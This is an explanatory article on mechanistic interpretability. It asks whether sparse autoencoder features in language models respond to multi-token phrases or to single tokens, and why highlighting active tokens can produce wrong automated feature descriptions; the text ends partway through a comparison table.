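# Attributing sparse autoencoder features to whole phrases or to single tokens

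## What does it mean to explain a feature by the words it responds to?

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such models produce their outputs, look for meaningful units in these numbers. One standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's internal state from a few active "features" at a time. Each feature has a value at every position in a text. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually collect passages where its value is high, highlight the words at those points, and look for what they have in common.

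Some features can be explained just by naming the words they respond to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, inspected 50 randomly chosen SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. By eye, they found a recognisable pattern in 38 of them and judged 16 of those 38 "context-free", meaning that the feature seemed to respond to one particular word or word piece wherever it occurred. The other 22 apparently depended on more than the highlighted word. Such features can also depend on the topic of the text, its language, or the words just before. When a feature responds to an expression of several words, such as "it is" or "on the basis of", the highlight may fall on the last word alone, and a description written from it may leave out the others.

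### How a language model reads text

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens often don't match any unit a reader would recognise. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

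At each token position the model keeps a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-2-7b. It begins as the token's embedding, a stored vector for that vocabulary item, and every layer then adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues' account of one layer, in slightly simplified notation, has two steps at position t:

m_t = x_t + Σ_h attention_h(x_t; x_1, …, x_t)

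x′_t = m_t + MLP(m_t)

The first step is attention. Each attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. A causal mask sets the weights on all later positions to zero. The second step is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the information at each position separately, so it moves nothing between positions. Any information that one token's vector contains about another token therefore came through attention, from earlier in the text.

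### What a feature is

An SAE takes one of these vectors as its input: one token position, at one layer. The basic form, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set it out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single feature i, the first line gives f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), where w_i is the feature's direction and b_i its bias. The feature is active when the vector x points far enough along w_i to make w_i · x + b_i positive. The second line rebuilds the original vector by adding up one decoder direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's value.

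There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. With so much room, good reconstruction alone would not force a feature to mean anything in particular, so the training also has to keep most features at zero. One way is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

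loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The last term is the sum of all feature values, and λ sets the penalty per unit of activity. The alternative is a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs. Its SAEs have 65,536 features, of which on average 128, or one in 512, are active for any one input.

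A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and sparse features as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of the model's MLP layer rather than to reconstruct its own input. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a cross-layer transcoder as one that also predicts contributions to the MLPs of all later layers.

A standard sparse autoencoder computes a feature's value at position t using only the model's vector at that position. So if a feature responds to a phrase, the model must already have combined information from its tokens into the vector at a single position.

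### Where a feature for "New York" can be active

In the sentence "She moved to New York.", a hypothetical feature for "New York" cannot distinguish New York from New Zealand at the word "New". Attention at that position covers only "She moved to New", so the vector there is the same as it would be in "She moved to New Zealand" or "She moved to New Orleans", and so is every feature value computed from it. "York" is the first position at which both words are available. Attention can pass that information to later positions, so the feature may also be active on the full stop or on words in the next sentence.

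Feucht and colleagues make the same point about "The Space Needle". A model cannot add facts about Seattle at "Space", because the next word could still be "Jam" or "Station". They note as an exception that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower before reading "el" and "Tower". Similarly, in a paragraph about the Statue of Liberty, a New York feature might activate at the word "New". That activation would be a guess based on the earlier text, since the model has not yet read the next word, and it would be just as high if that word were "Jersey".

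The highlighting for our sentence would therefore mark "York" but not "New". A different feature that responds to the single token "York", including in "the Duke of York", would produce the same highlighting in our sentence.

### Three things that go by the name of token-level attribution

People use "highlighting" or "token-level attribution" to mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion about phrases comes from treating these as the same.

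An activation map displays the feature's value at each position in a text, f_i(x_1), f_i(x_2) and so on. It shows where the feature is active, but not which tokens caused the activity. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circuit Insights* that "activations do not always reveal which input tokens caused the feature to fire". Their example is a feature that is active on references to entities already mentioned. The map highlights the later reference, but not the earlier mention that makes it a reference. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) addresses the same problem in SAEs applied to images. It treats the location of high activation as a correlational hint and uses a separate procedure to find the parts of the image that drive the activation.

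Input attribution scores each token up to a chosen position by how much it contributes to the feature's value at that position. Several methods compute these scores, and they differ in their formulas and in which contributions they miss.

Whole-phrase attribution gives a group of tokens one score for their combined effect. This is a descriptive name for a family of methods that go by various other names in the literature.

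A case study in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first two can differ. The DePass method splits every internal vector into one share per input token and carries the shares through the layers. The case study applies it to an SAE feature in Llama-3.1-8B that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels "climate change and its associated impacts". The prompt begins "In exploring the relationship between climate change and urban planning" and mentions "environmental considerations" in its second sentence.

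| Position | Feature's value there | Share from "climate" | Share from the token at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "climate" | 35.25 | 26.88 | 26.88 |
| "change" | 15.69 | 16.50 | 0.56 |
| "environmental" | 7.47 | 9.44 | −0.66 |

A share can exceed the total because other tokens have negative shares. An activation map would show only the feature's values, in the second column, so a reader would think the feature responds to "change" and "environmental". According to the attribution, nearly all of the activity at both words comes from "climate", which is 21 tokens before "environmental".

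Hong and colleagues compute these shares with the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The scores therefore count what attention carried from "climate" to "change", but leave out any effect "change" had on how much attention went to "climate". They also chose the example as an illustration, so it cannot show how often maps and attributions disagree.

Neither the feature's values nor the shares show the joint effect of "climate" and "change". The shares always add up to the whole, so any joint effect is divided among single tokens. As a made-up example, suppose that at "York" the word itself adds 3 to the sum inside the ReLU, "New" adds another 3 through attention, and the bias is −4. With both words present, the feature's value is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. With only one, the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. We could credit each word with 1 of the 2 units, but that would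 hide the fact that the feature is active only when both words are present.

### What counts as a phrase feature

The term phrase feature needs a definition that does not depend on which tokens happen to be highlighted. Let A(s) be the highest value a feature reaches on a stretch of text s, when s stands in a neutral context, meaning surrounding text that suggests neither the expression nor its topic. For an expression e made of tokens t_1, …, t_n, with n at least 2, the feature is a phrase feature for e if

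A(e) > max(A(t_1), …, A(t_n))

by a clear margin and across several neutral contexts. In words: no single token of the expression, placed in a neutral context, matches the activation that the full expression brings about. How large the margin should be is a matter of choice. A feature that reaches 10 on the phrase and 9 on its last word is hardly worth the name.

By this standard, the feature's "climate change" label looks doubtful. The feature's value was 35.25 at "climate", before the model had read "change", and less than half that at "change". The words before "climate" in that prompt are fairly bland, though not strictly neutral. This evidence suggests that the feature depends on the word "climate" and can activate without "change".

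The closest precedent for the definition comes from work on neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. A neuron had to be active on the pair XY, but inactive when X was followed by anything else or Y was preceded by anything else. For the 21 compounds it tried, the study found many neurons that met this criterion almost perfectly. On a much wider body of text, however, the same neurons were also active on a great variety of unrelated word sequences.

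So passing a test of this kind shows that a unit needs the whole phrase, but the unit may also respond to other things, and the definition above allows this. SAEs are meant largely to separate such mixed responses, and Bricken and colleagues found a "prime factors" feature in one of their larger dictionaries. Results on neurons carry over to features only in part. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a substantial fraction of active transcoder features closely match a single neuron, but their result is for late layers, and the compound-word neurons are in early ones.

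A definition could also be based on frequencies in ordinary text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counts a neuron as a detector of three-token sequences if a set of at most 50 such sequences accounts for at least 95% of its activations, and if it is active at least 95% of the time when one of them occurs. But a neuron that responds only to a rare token could meet this definition if the token nearly always appears in the same few sequences. The definition used here therefore places each token on its own in a neutral context.

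Three other kinds of feature are easy to mistake for phrase features. The first responds to a particular token within a particular topic. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in a single dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Such a feature depends on context but doesn't require any particular neighbouring word. It can still satisfy the inequality above if the phrase being tested includes a word like "theorem" that signals the topic. Replacing that word with another mathematical term distinguishes the two kinds, because the token-in-topic feature stays active while the activation of a feature for the exact phrase drops.

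Some features respond to a word that the tokenizer has split. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which reaches the model as "Libert" and "arian". Bricken and colleagues describe an Arabic-script feature that, when a character takes up two tokens, is typically active only on the second. These cases also formally satisfy the inequality, but the pieces belong to one written word (or one letter). Another tokenizer might make the word a single token, which would remove the problem, while "New York" would normally remain two words. A highlighted "arian" also misleads few readers, because they see the rest of the word beside it.

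It is less clear whether the model itself treats split words and phrases differently. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took the output of an early attention layer at the last token of one split word and inserted it while the model processed another word with the same last token. This closed 50.8% of the gap between the model's representations of the two words. The same operation on ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2%. But "the cat" is not a fixed expression, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model treats "New York" more like a split word or an ordinary sequence. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model processes names and split words similarly, since information about the individual tokens fades in the same way at the last token of both.

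The third kind of feature responds to the subject or language of a whole text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes neurons that are active on French text or on code in the programming language Go. One of them is active on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the code is Go. Such a unit can be active across most of a passage without any short expression being responsible. Some of these features would track what the writer is doing, whatever the wording. Wang and colleagues use the example of backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan for another while reasoning. A writer can backtrack without using the word "wait", and the word can appear where there is no backtracking, as on a sign that reads "Please wait by the entrance". A feature for backtracking should be active in the first case but not the second, so no list of tokens or phrases would describe it fully.

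## How does a model compute a feature for a phrase, and how common are such features?

The computation of a phrase feature is easiest to follow in a model with a single layer, such as GELU-1L, a small research model with eight attention heads and one MLP of 1,024 neurons. Researchers have trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of those neurons. Feature 4542 of this SAE activates most strongly on the word "is" directly after "it" or "It", and in many of the top passages a punctuation mark comes before the pronoun. Someone describing the feature from those passages would probably include the punctuation.

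### "It is" in a one-layer model

Written out token by token, the input to the MLP at position t is

m_t = x_t + Σ_h Σ_s a_h(t, s) O_h x_s

Here a_h(t, s) is the weight that head h gives to position s, and the matrix O_h converts the vector at s into what the head adds at t. A linear function of m_t would split neatly into one contribution per token and head. The MLP is not linear, so in 2024 a group of researchers approximated it. They took a text on which feature 4542 was highly active and calculated the derivative of the sum inside the feature's ReLU with respect to m_t. The result is a vector v. For inputs close to that text the sum is roughly, up to a constant,

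v · m_t = v · x_t + Σ_h Σ_s a_h(t, s) (v · O_h x_s)

The term v · x_t is the direct path, the current token's contribution without attention. The researchers ranked all 48,262 items in the model's vocabulary by this term, and "is" came first and "are" second. In the same ranking for head 0, the top three items were variants of "it". So the feature combines "is" from the current token with the earlier "it" from head 0.

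The approximation has weak points. It ignores a rescaling step just before the MLP, and when the researchers included that step, the ranking for the direct path filled up with tokens that made little sense. For feature 10996 in the same SAE, it also understated how much attention mattered. The feature's values on actual prompts are better evidence:

| Prompt | Value of feature 4542 |
|---|---|
| ". It is" | 1.903 |
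| "It is" | 1.820 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |
| "undes it is" | 1.626 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| ". It are" | 0.151 |

Changing "is" to "are" removes 92% of the activation. Punctuation matters far less. A full stop before "It is" adds only 0.083, or less than 5%. The size of the effect depends on the comparison, since ", it is" scores 0.343 more than "then it is". Perhaps the feature responds best when "it is" opens a clause, as it also does in a bare "It is" at the start of a text. But the feature clearly activates without punctuation. Punctuation was probably so prominent in the top passages because nearly all the candidates contained "it is", so a small increase in activation was enough to decide which ranked highest.

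The researchers deliberately chose "stitial" and "undes" for the prompts. In real passages, head 1 seemed to contribute a little at punctuation marks, but the full stop came only 9,097th in the ranking for that head. The top twenty, which included "stitial" and "undes", were word fragments with no visible connection to the feature. Both fragments raised the feature's value above its value for "then it is". This effect remains unexplained, and no sensible description of the feature would mention it.

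All of these prompts include "it", so they don't complete the test for a phrase feature. The test also needs the feature's value on "is" after some other word, as in "that is". For now, the evidence that "it" matters comes from the top passages and the approximation for head 0.

### A topic in place of a fixed word

Feature 4958 of the same SAE is also active mainly on "is", but in texts about theology or politics. For its direct path, "is" again ranks first, followed by other forms of "to be". Head 0 adds to this by attending from "is" to "is" itself. Head 4 supplies the context, contributing at "spirit" in one passage, "Plato" in another and the "ism" of words like "fundamentalism" in a third. Its ranking lists related words: "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death", "Divine".

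Both features have the same form in the equation above, adding a contribution from the current token to contributions that attention brings from other tokens. For feature 4542, only variants of "it" score highly in head 0, so the result is close to a fixed expression. For feature 4958, any of a large family of words can contribute, at various distances from "is", so replacing "soul" with "Divine" should leave the feature active. An activation map would highlight "is" for both features.

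Feature computation is already much harder to trace in a model with two layers. GELU-2L, the two-layer sister model, has a feature for the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': 'John'}. One head in the first layer contributes strongly at the token just before that apostrophe, and its attention falls off steeply for tokens further back, so it acts as a detector of the neighbouring token. But the researchers also hoped to express the feature in terms of a few features from the first layer's SAE, and they found 512 whose connection to it was more than two standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution over 16,384 features would put about 370 there, so few of the 512 stand out as real components of the feature.

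### Joining tokens in larger models

Much of the evidence for larger models comes from words that the tokenizer splits, because researchers know what the joined result should be. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024) took the vector at the last token of a split word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. If Llama-2-7B then wrote out all the original tokens, that single vector must have been enough to identify the whole word. This worked for 64% of words using vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% using a vector from at least one layer. The model failed to repeat the other 22.6% from any layer's vector, so it may not have a joined representation for every word.

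A separate experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows that the token's position in the word matters. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish real words from nonsense words made of shuffled tokens. It was right up to 89% of the time when it used the vector at the last token. It reached only 61% when it used the vector at the second-to-last token in words of three or more tokens, although those tokens had also often occurred together in the model's training text.

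Whole phrases are harder to study, since no single-token version of "Star Wars" exists for comparison. Feucht and colleagues instead trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at a position and the tokens near it from the vector at that position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy drops in the early layers for both the earlier tokens and the current one. It does not drop this way at "Star" or at ordinary tokens. The vector at "Wars" seems to lose information about the separate words as the model builds a representation of the film.

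They turned this into a score for any sequence of tokens, which is high when information about tokens inside the sequence fades and information about tokens outside it does not. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and about 900 for Llama-3-8b. Only 5% of those for Llama-3-8b were split words or named entities. Its vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2-7b's, so it has fewer split words to join. Some of the other sequences were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". These results are some of the most direct evidence that models treat ordinary phrases as units, but the evidence is weak. The method found less than 2% of the split words in the text, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a true unit from a scoring error.

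The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from more recent work by Busigin and Pinter, who split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and compared pairs of them. As noted above, copying the output of one early attention layer between words with the same last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", closed about half of the gap between them. In pairs with the same beginning, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in that layer closed 53%. So attention carries the identity of the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Attention and the MLP play the same roles in computing feature 4542.

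Their measurements also show that attention heads can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. One head closed 17% of the gap by itself, and two others closed 7% between them, for a sum of 24%. All three together closed 39%.

Models need more layers to assemble longer words. For a word in two pieces, the vector at the last position held enough information after layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. For a word in six pieces, this took until layer 6. The pieces in between help pass information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. The stages were spread over one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding (a scheme that makes relative distances easy to use) and over five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. An SAE on a very early layer may therefore have no feature for a long phrase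 because the model has not assembled it yet.

Researchers disagree about how the MLP does its part. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it looks up the word in a kind of inner lexicon. When they removed the MLP updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the share of words they could read from the vector fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks up discrete entries, because the joined representation improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. That argument is weak because the scaling happens after the MLP has computed its output, so a lookup with a sharp threshold could produce the same smooth curve. The disagreement matters for phrase features because a sum of token contributions describes an all-or-nothing lookup badly.

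This evidence is more about words split into several tokens, whether artificially or naturally, than about phrases. Busigin and Pinter could only test words that also exist as a single token, and they leave open whether rare words and proper names are processed the same way. For a loose, frequent expression like "it is", GELU-1L still provides better evidence, although it is a small model.

### Room for millions of phrases

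GELU-1L's vocabulary allows about 2.3 billion different pairs of tokens. No model has a neuron for each pair, but it doesn't need one, because features can share neurons. This sharing, called superposition, lets a model represent more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains why it suits sequences of tokens, or n-grams. Features that share neurons interfere with each other when they are present at once, but only one pair of tokens can be the current pair at any given position, so features for different pairs don't interfere.

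The study's example is "social security" in Pythia-1B, where three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase. Like the study's other compound-word neurons, each also responds to unrelated sequences, sometimes more strongly. But those sequences differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Neurons that work this way should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron off until several contributions arrive together. The study found this pattern mainly in the early layers of the Pythia models.

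By contrast, *Neurons in Large Language Models* found neurons dedicated to small sets of tokens or three-token sequences in Meta's OPT models. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 neurons for single tokens. The number of three-token sequences with a dedicated neuron rises sharply at 30 billion parameters, and each layer covers mostly sequences that earlier layers did not. Larger models may have enough neurons to dedicate some to specific tokens or sequences. But the OPT study used a little over 5 million tokens for this analysis, compared with 300 million for the examples of shared neurons in Pythia. A larger sample might show that some of the seemingly dedicated neurons are shared.

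The OPT study also offers a possible explanation for the fading that Feucht and colleagues measured in Llama. When active, a neuron for a single token adds a vector to the residual stream, and for more than 80% of these neurons that vector points away from the token that activated them. The model may therefore be removing the identity of the current token while it adds information about what might come next. Neither study tested whether such neurons cause the fading at the end of names.

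### Why sparse autoencoders learn short sequences

An SAE feature for "social security" could pick out the sum of those three neurons and so recover a unit that the model really uses. It could also exist because the sequence is frequent in the SAE's training text. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue from two observations that frequency explains a great deal.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, was given only the last few tokens of its input, and the resulting vectors were compared with those from the full text. Three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-text vectors well, even in later layers. Most of what an SAE has to reconstruct at a given position therefore depends on the last few words. In a large collection of web text, many short sequences also occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length.

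The training loss includes every occurrence of a phrase, so a feature that reproduces the typical vector for "of the" reduces the error each time the phrase appears, using only one active feature. A feature for a subtle connection across three paragraphs may be more interesting, but it can reduce the error only rarely. In line with this, Dooms and Wilhelm found that a public SAE for GPT-2 small reconstructs common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features.

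They then fed the model each token on its own and found that 76% of the layer 8 SAE's features activated on at least one token. They also tried to predict which tokens would activate each of these features. The prediction matched the most activating token for 39% and at least one activating token for 66%. The other 24% of features did not activate on any token alone. Some of those presumably need a phrase, but a minority of the layer's features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

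Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the SAE's features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The two groups must overlap, since even the low estimate for single tokens brings the total above 100%. The figure for pairs can't be read as the share of phrase features, because a feature for "the" will also be active on "in the" and "of the".

Their remedy doubles as a test of the explanation. They gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary item, which it adds to the reconstruction according to the current token:

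x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

The encoder is unchanged, but because the current token is already accounted for, a feature that only reproduces that token is no longer useful. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of features were strongly active on any single token alone. Some features still represent simple patterns. The first 25 in one of these SAEs include one for "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that", and one for "If" after punctuation. Dooms and Wilhelm also took the passage on which each feature was most active and fed in progressively longer endings of it until the feature activated. More features needed at least three tokens than in an ordinary SAE.

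This is good evidence that the training text shapes which single-token features an SAE learns. The same argument is plausible for phrases but untested, since a lookup table for longer sequences has only been proposed as future work. A feature isn't artificial just because it responds to frequent text. The language model was trained on similar text, and recognising common expressions helps it predict the next token. For instance, feature 4542 raises the probability of "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended", which are sensible continuations of "it is".

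### How common phrase features are

No one in these studies set out to count phrase features. One way to approach the number is to count the features that a list of single tokens describes well and see how many are left. WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, does this for transcoders. (Its companion, CircuitLens, deals with features that depend on context.)

WeightLens uses the weights to find tokens whose embeddings match a feature's encoder direction far better than the rest of the vocabulary. It adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that connect unusually strongly to this one. Then it runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. The feature has a validated description if any tokens remain, which happened for 32.7% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 58.8% in GPT-2 and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

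The remaining features (67.3% for Gemma-2-2B) include phrase features, but also features like 4958 that depend on a topic, features for the language or subject of a whole text, and features for split words. Others may respond to so many tokens that none stands out in the weights. Some may have no pattern that anyone could put into words, since Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are based on the features' activations, also tend to score badly where WeightLens fails.

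The features that WeightLens validates also include phrase features. Suppose a feature reaches 2 on "York" alone and 10 on "New York". It would meet any reasonable definition of a phrase feature, but WeightLens could validate the description "York" because that token alone activates it. In Golimblevskaia and colleagues' own evaluation, WeightLens did worse than activation-based methods on whether a feature is active mainly on inputs that fit its description. They take this as a hint that many validated features depend on context. The share of features that WeightLens doesn't validate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of phrase features.

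The percentages also don't show how much layers differ. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features with validated tokens are common in early layers, become scarce in the middle and partly recover towards the end. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has very few, and most of its features respond to highly specific patterns in context. In layer 21, many of the validated features link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for". Such a feature needs only "apologize" in the input and then makes "for" more likely. Because the rest of the phrase is in the output, this is a single-token feature by the definition used here.

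Reading features one by one gives a rougher but more direct estimate of how common phrase features are. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features of a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Fourteen respond to a single token or a set of single tokens, such as "recipe" or "told". Four respond to sequences of two tokens, two depend on context in some other way, and one has no clear pattern. If those 21 are typical, the true share of features for two-token sequences could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%. Only one of the four responds to fixed phrases in the everyday sense, namely expressions of cause such as "due to". The other three respond to whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize", to numbers in brackets, and to the "s" in "20s".

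## Why do highlighted tokens lead to wrong descriptions of phrase features?

Dooms and Wilhelm labelled 21 features by hand, but a single SAE can have tens of thousands, so researchers usually have another language model write the descriptions. In July 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300. Researchers normally give the describing model only a few texts with some tokens marked. If the feature also depends on an unmarked word, the marks don't show this and the model has to infer it.

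### From activating texts to a description

The procedure starts by finding texts that strongly activate the feature. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran about 89 million sentences through their models. For each feature, they kept the 1,000 sentences with the highest activation on any token and showed 5 to 50 of them to the model that writes the descriptions.

Some errors come from this choice of texts. Punctuation can dominate the top passages even though it adds little to the activation, as with feature 4542. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on top passages were too narrow, and that sampling from the feature's whole range of activation gave better scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. The stored passages can also lack an important trigger. *From Input to Output* (2026)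 describes a feature whose strongest trigger in a scan of short artificial prompts was "endforeach", a PHP keyword. None of the feature's examples on Neuronpedia contained it.

The next step is to mark the active tokens, but the marks usually don't show the whole phrase. EleutherAI illustrates its format with idioms marked from beginning to end, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". A feature that needs the whole idiom could hardly produce those marks. In "he was over the moon", the mark would probably fall on "moon" or later.

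A feature in *From Input to Output* is an extreme case. None of 255,994 vocabulary items activated it on their own, but 39 did when placed directly after "Despite". An activation map of these prompts would highlight those 39 items but not "Despite".

Researchers often remove the weaker marks as well. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, mark a token only if the feature's activation on it is at least 60% of the highest value in the text. If a feature's activations on the four words of "on the basis of" were 1, 3, 5 and 10, only "of" would be marked.

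Finally, Puri and colleagues instruct the describing model to concentrate on the marked tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". In one of their prompt's worked examples, "all" is marked in three sentences, including one with "all over the world", and the answer given is "Presence of the word 'all'". They mention that activations depend on preceding words, but only as a reason not to rely on later ones. A model that follows these instructions for feature 4542 should answer "the word 'is'".

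The instruction makes sense for the many features that respond to single tokens, because a describing model that looks for a theme in the surrounding text is likely to invent one. But for phrase features, it discourages the model from looking at the words it needs. Puri and colleagues got better descriptions on average than the ones on Neuronpedia, but they also changed the text collection and other parts of the procedure, so the instruction may not be the reason.

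Wang and colleagues go to the other extreme and forbid the describing model to look for a trigger token, since their features have one value for a whole passage. Meng and colleagues' instructions for a model that checks existing descriptions are better suited to phrases. The model has to consider the marked token together with the text before it, and must not attribute the activation to later text, which cannot have caused it. For instance, it should reject "closing parenthesis" as a description of a feature that is active on the digit before the parenthesis.

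EleutherAI tried to get the describing model to pay more attention to context by having it list activating and contextual tokens and reason about them step by step. Scores did not improve significantly, and the model often focused on irrelevant details and gave vague answers. The describing model was Llama 3 70B, and stronger models may do better. Puri and colleagues replaced the highlighting with a list of the most active tokens and their values, which raised scores slightly. Such a list still leaves out "it" when only "is" is active.

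### What the scores measure

Scoring the descriptions could in principle reveal these mistakes, depending on which texts the test includes and whether it evaluates individual tokens or whole texts.

In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neurons, a model reads a feature's description and a text, then predicts the feature's value at every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that use simulation or a close variant, and warns that a high score may partly reflect the simulating model's skill at spotting patterns.

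EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" is too broad, while "stop after don't" is too narrow. The broad description still tends to score well in simulation. A model that predicts activity on every "stop" is right wherever the feature is active and on almost every other token, since few tokens are "stop". Puri and colleagues found a similar weakness in descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were barely better than average on two of the researchers' own measures and worse than average on a third, which tests whether a neuron also responds to things its description leaves out.

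In detection, a model is given a feature's description and picks which of several whole texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per feature, spread evenly over its range of activation, and 20 random texts on which it was inactive. Fuzzing uses only activating texts, with some tokens marked. The marks were on the active tokens in 50 texts and on randomly chosen inactive tokens in 20, and the model had to say which texts were marked correctly. Both scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, features from an SAE with random weights scored 54% on detection and 55% on fuzzing.

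Puri and colleagues propose four measures that treat a sentence as one unit and use the feature's strongest activation in it.

For clarity, a model writes new sentences from the description. If p is the share of pairs in which a new sentence activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary one,

clarity = |2p − 1|

Clarity is 1 when every new sentence activates the feature more strongly than every ordinary one, and 0 when new sentences do so in half of the comparisons. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing sentences, which a model first sorts by whether they express the description. Purity measures how much of the top of the ranking is filled by sentences that fit the description when these existing sentences are ranked by activation.

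Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors, let the model continue some texts, and count how many continuations express the description. If that share is R₀ with the feature set to zero and R_max with the best factor,

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if no factor increases the share. An increase from 10% to 40%, for example, gives 0.33.

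Clarity is probably the most useful of these metrics for phrases. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was described as "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because new sentences written about belts did not activate the feature strongly. The existing sentences probably included too few ordinary belts to expose the mistake. Of the 500 sentences rated for each feature, 50 came from the strongest activations, and these did contain "belt", so the description seemed to fit. The other 450 came from lower ranges, where the word would be rare.

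Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features whose descriptions are close to the right concept but too imprecise to activate them. Mean clarity also fell from 0.57 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.46 in one with about 65,000, and they suggest that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely. Some of these finer concepts may be phrases, but a description can be imprecise in many other ways.

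### Three descriptions of the "it is" feature

We can use feature 4542 to compare detection and fuzzing. Suppose for simplicity that it is active only on "is" directly after "it", and that the judging model applies each description literally. The tests have the same numbers of texts as EleutherAI's, and each text has 32 tokens, as in *Group-SAE* (2024). The word "is" makes up 1% of the tokens in ordinary text.

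In detection, a judge given the description "the word 'is'" correctly accepts all 50 activating texts. But a random text of 32 tokens has a 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, chance of containing "is", so the judge also wrongly accepts about 5 of the 20 inactive texts. Its balanced accuracy is about 86%. Given "the phrase 'it is'", the judge classifies every text correctly.

The description "impersonal statements" covers "there is no doubt", which doesn't activate the feature, and excludes "I read the book, and it is long", which does. At "is", the model hasn't yet processed the next word, so the feature can't distinguish "it is long" from "it is advisable" unless the earlier text indicates which is coming. If half of the activating texts and one in ten of the inactive texts contain an impersonal statement, the description's detection score is (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%.

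| Description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
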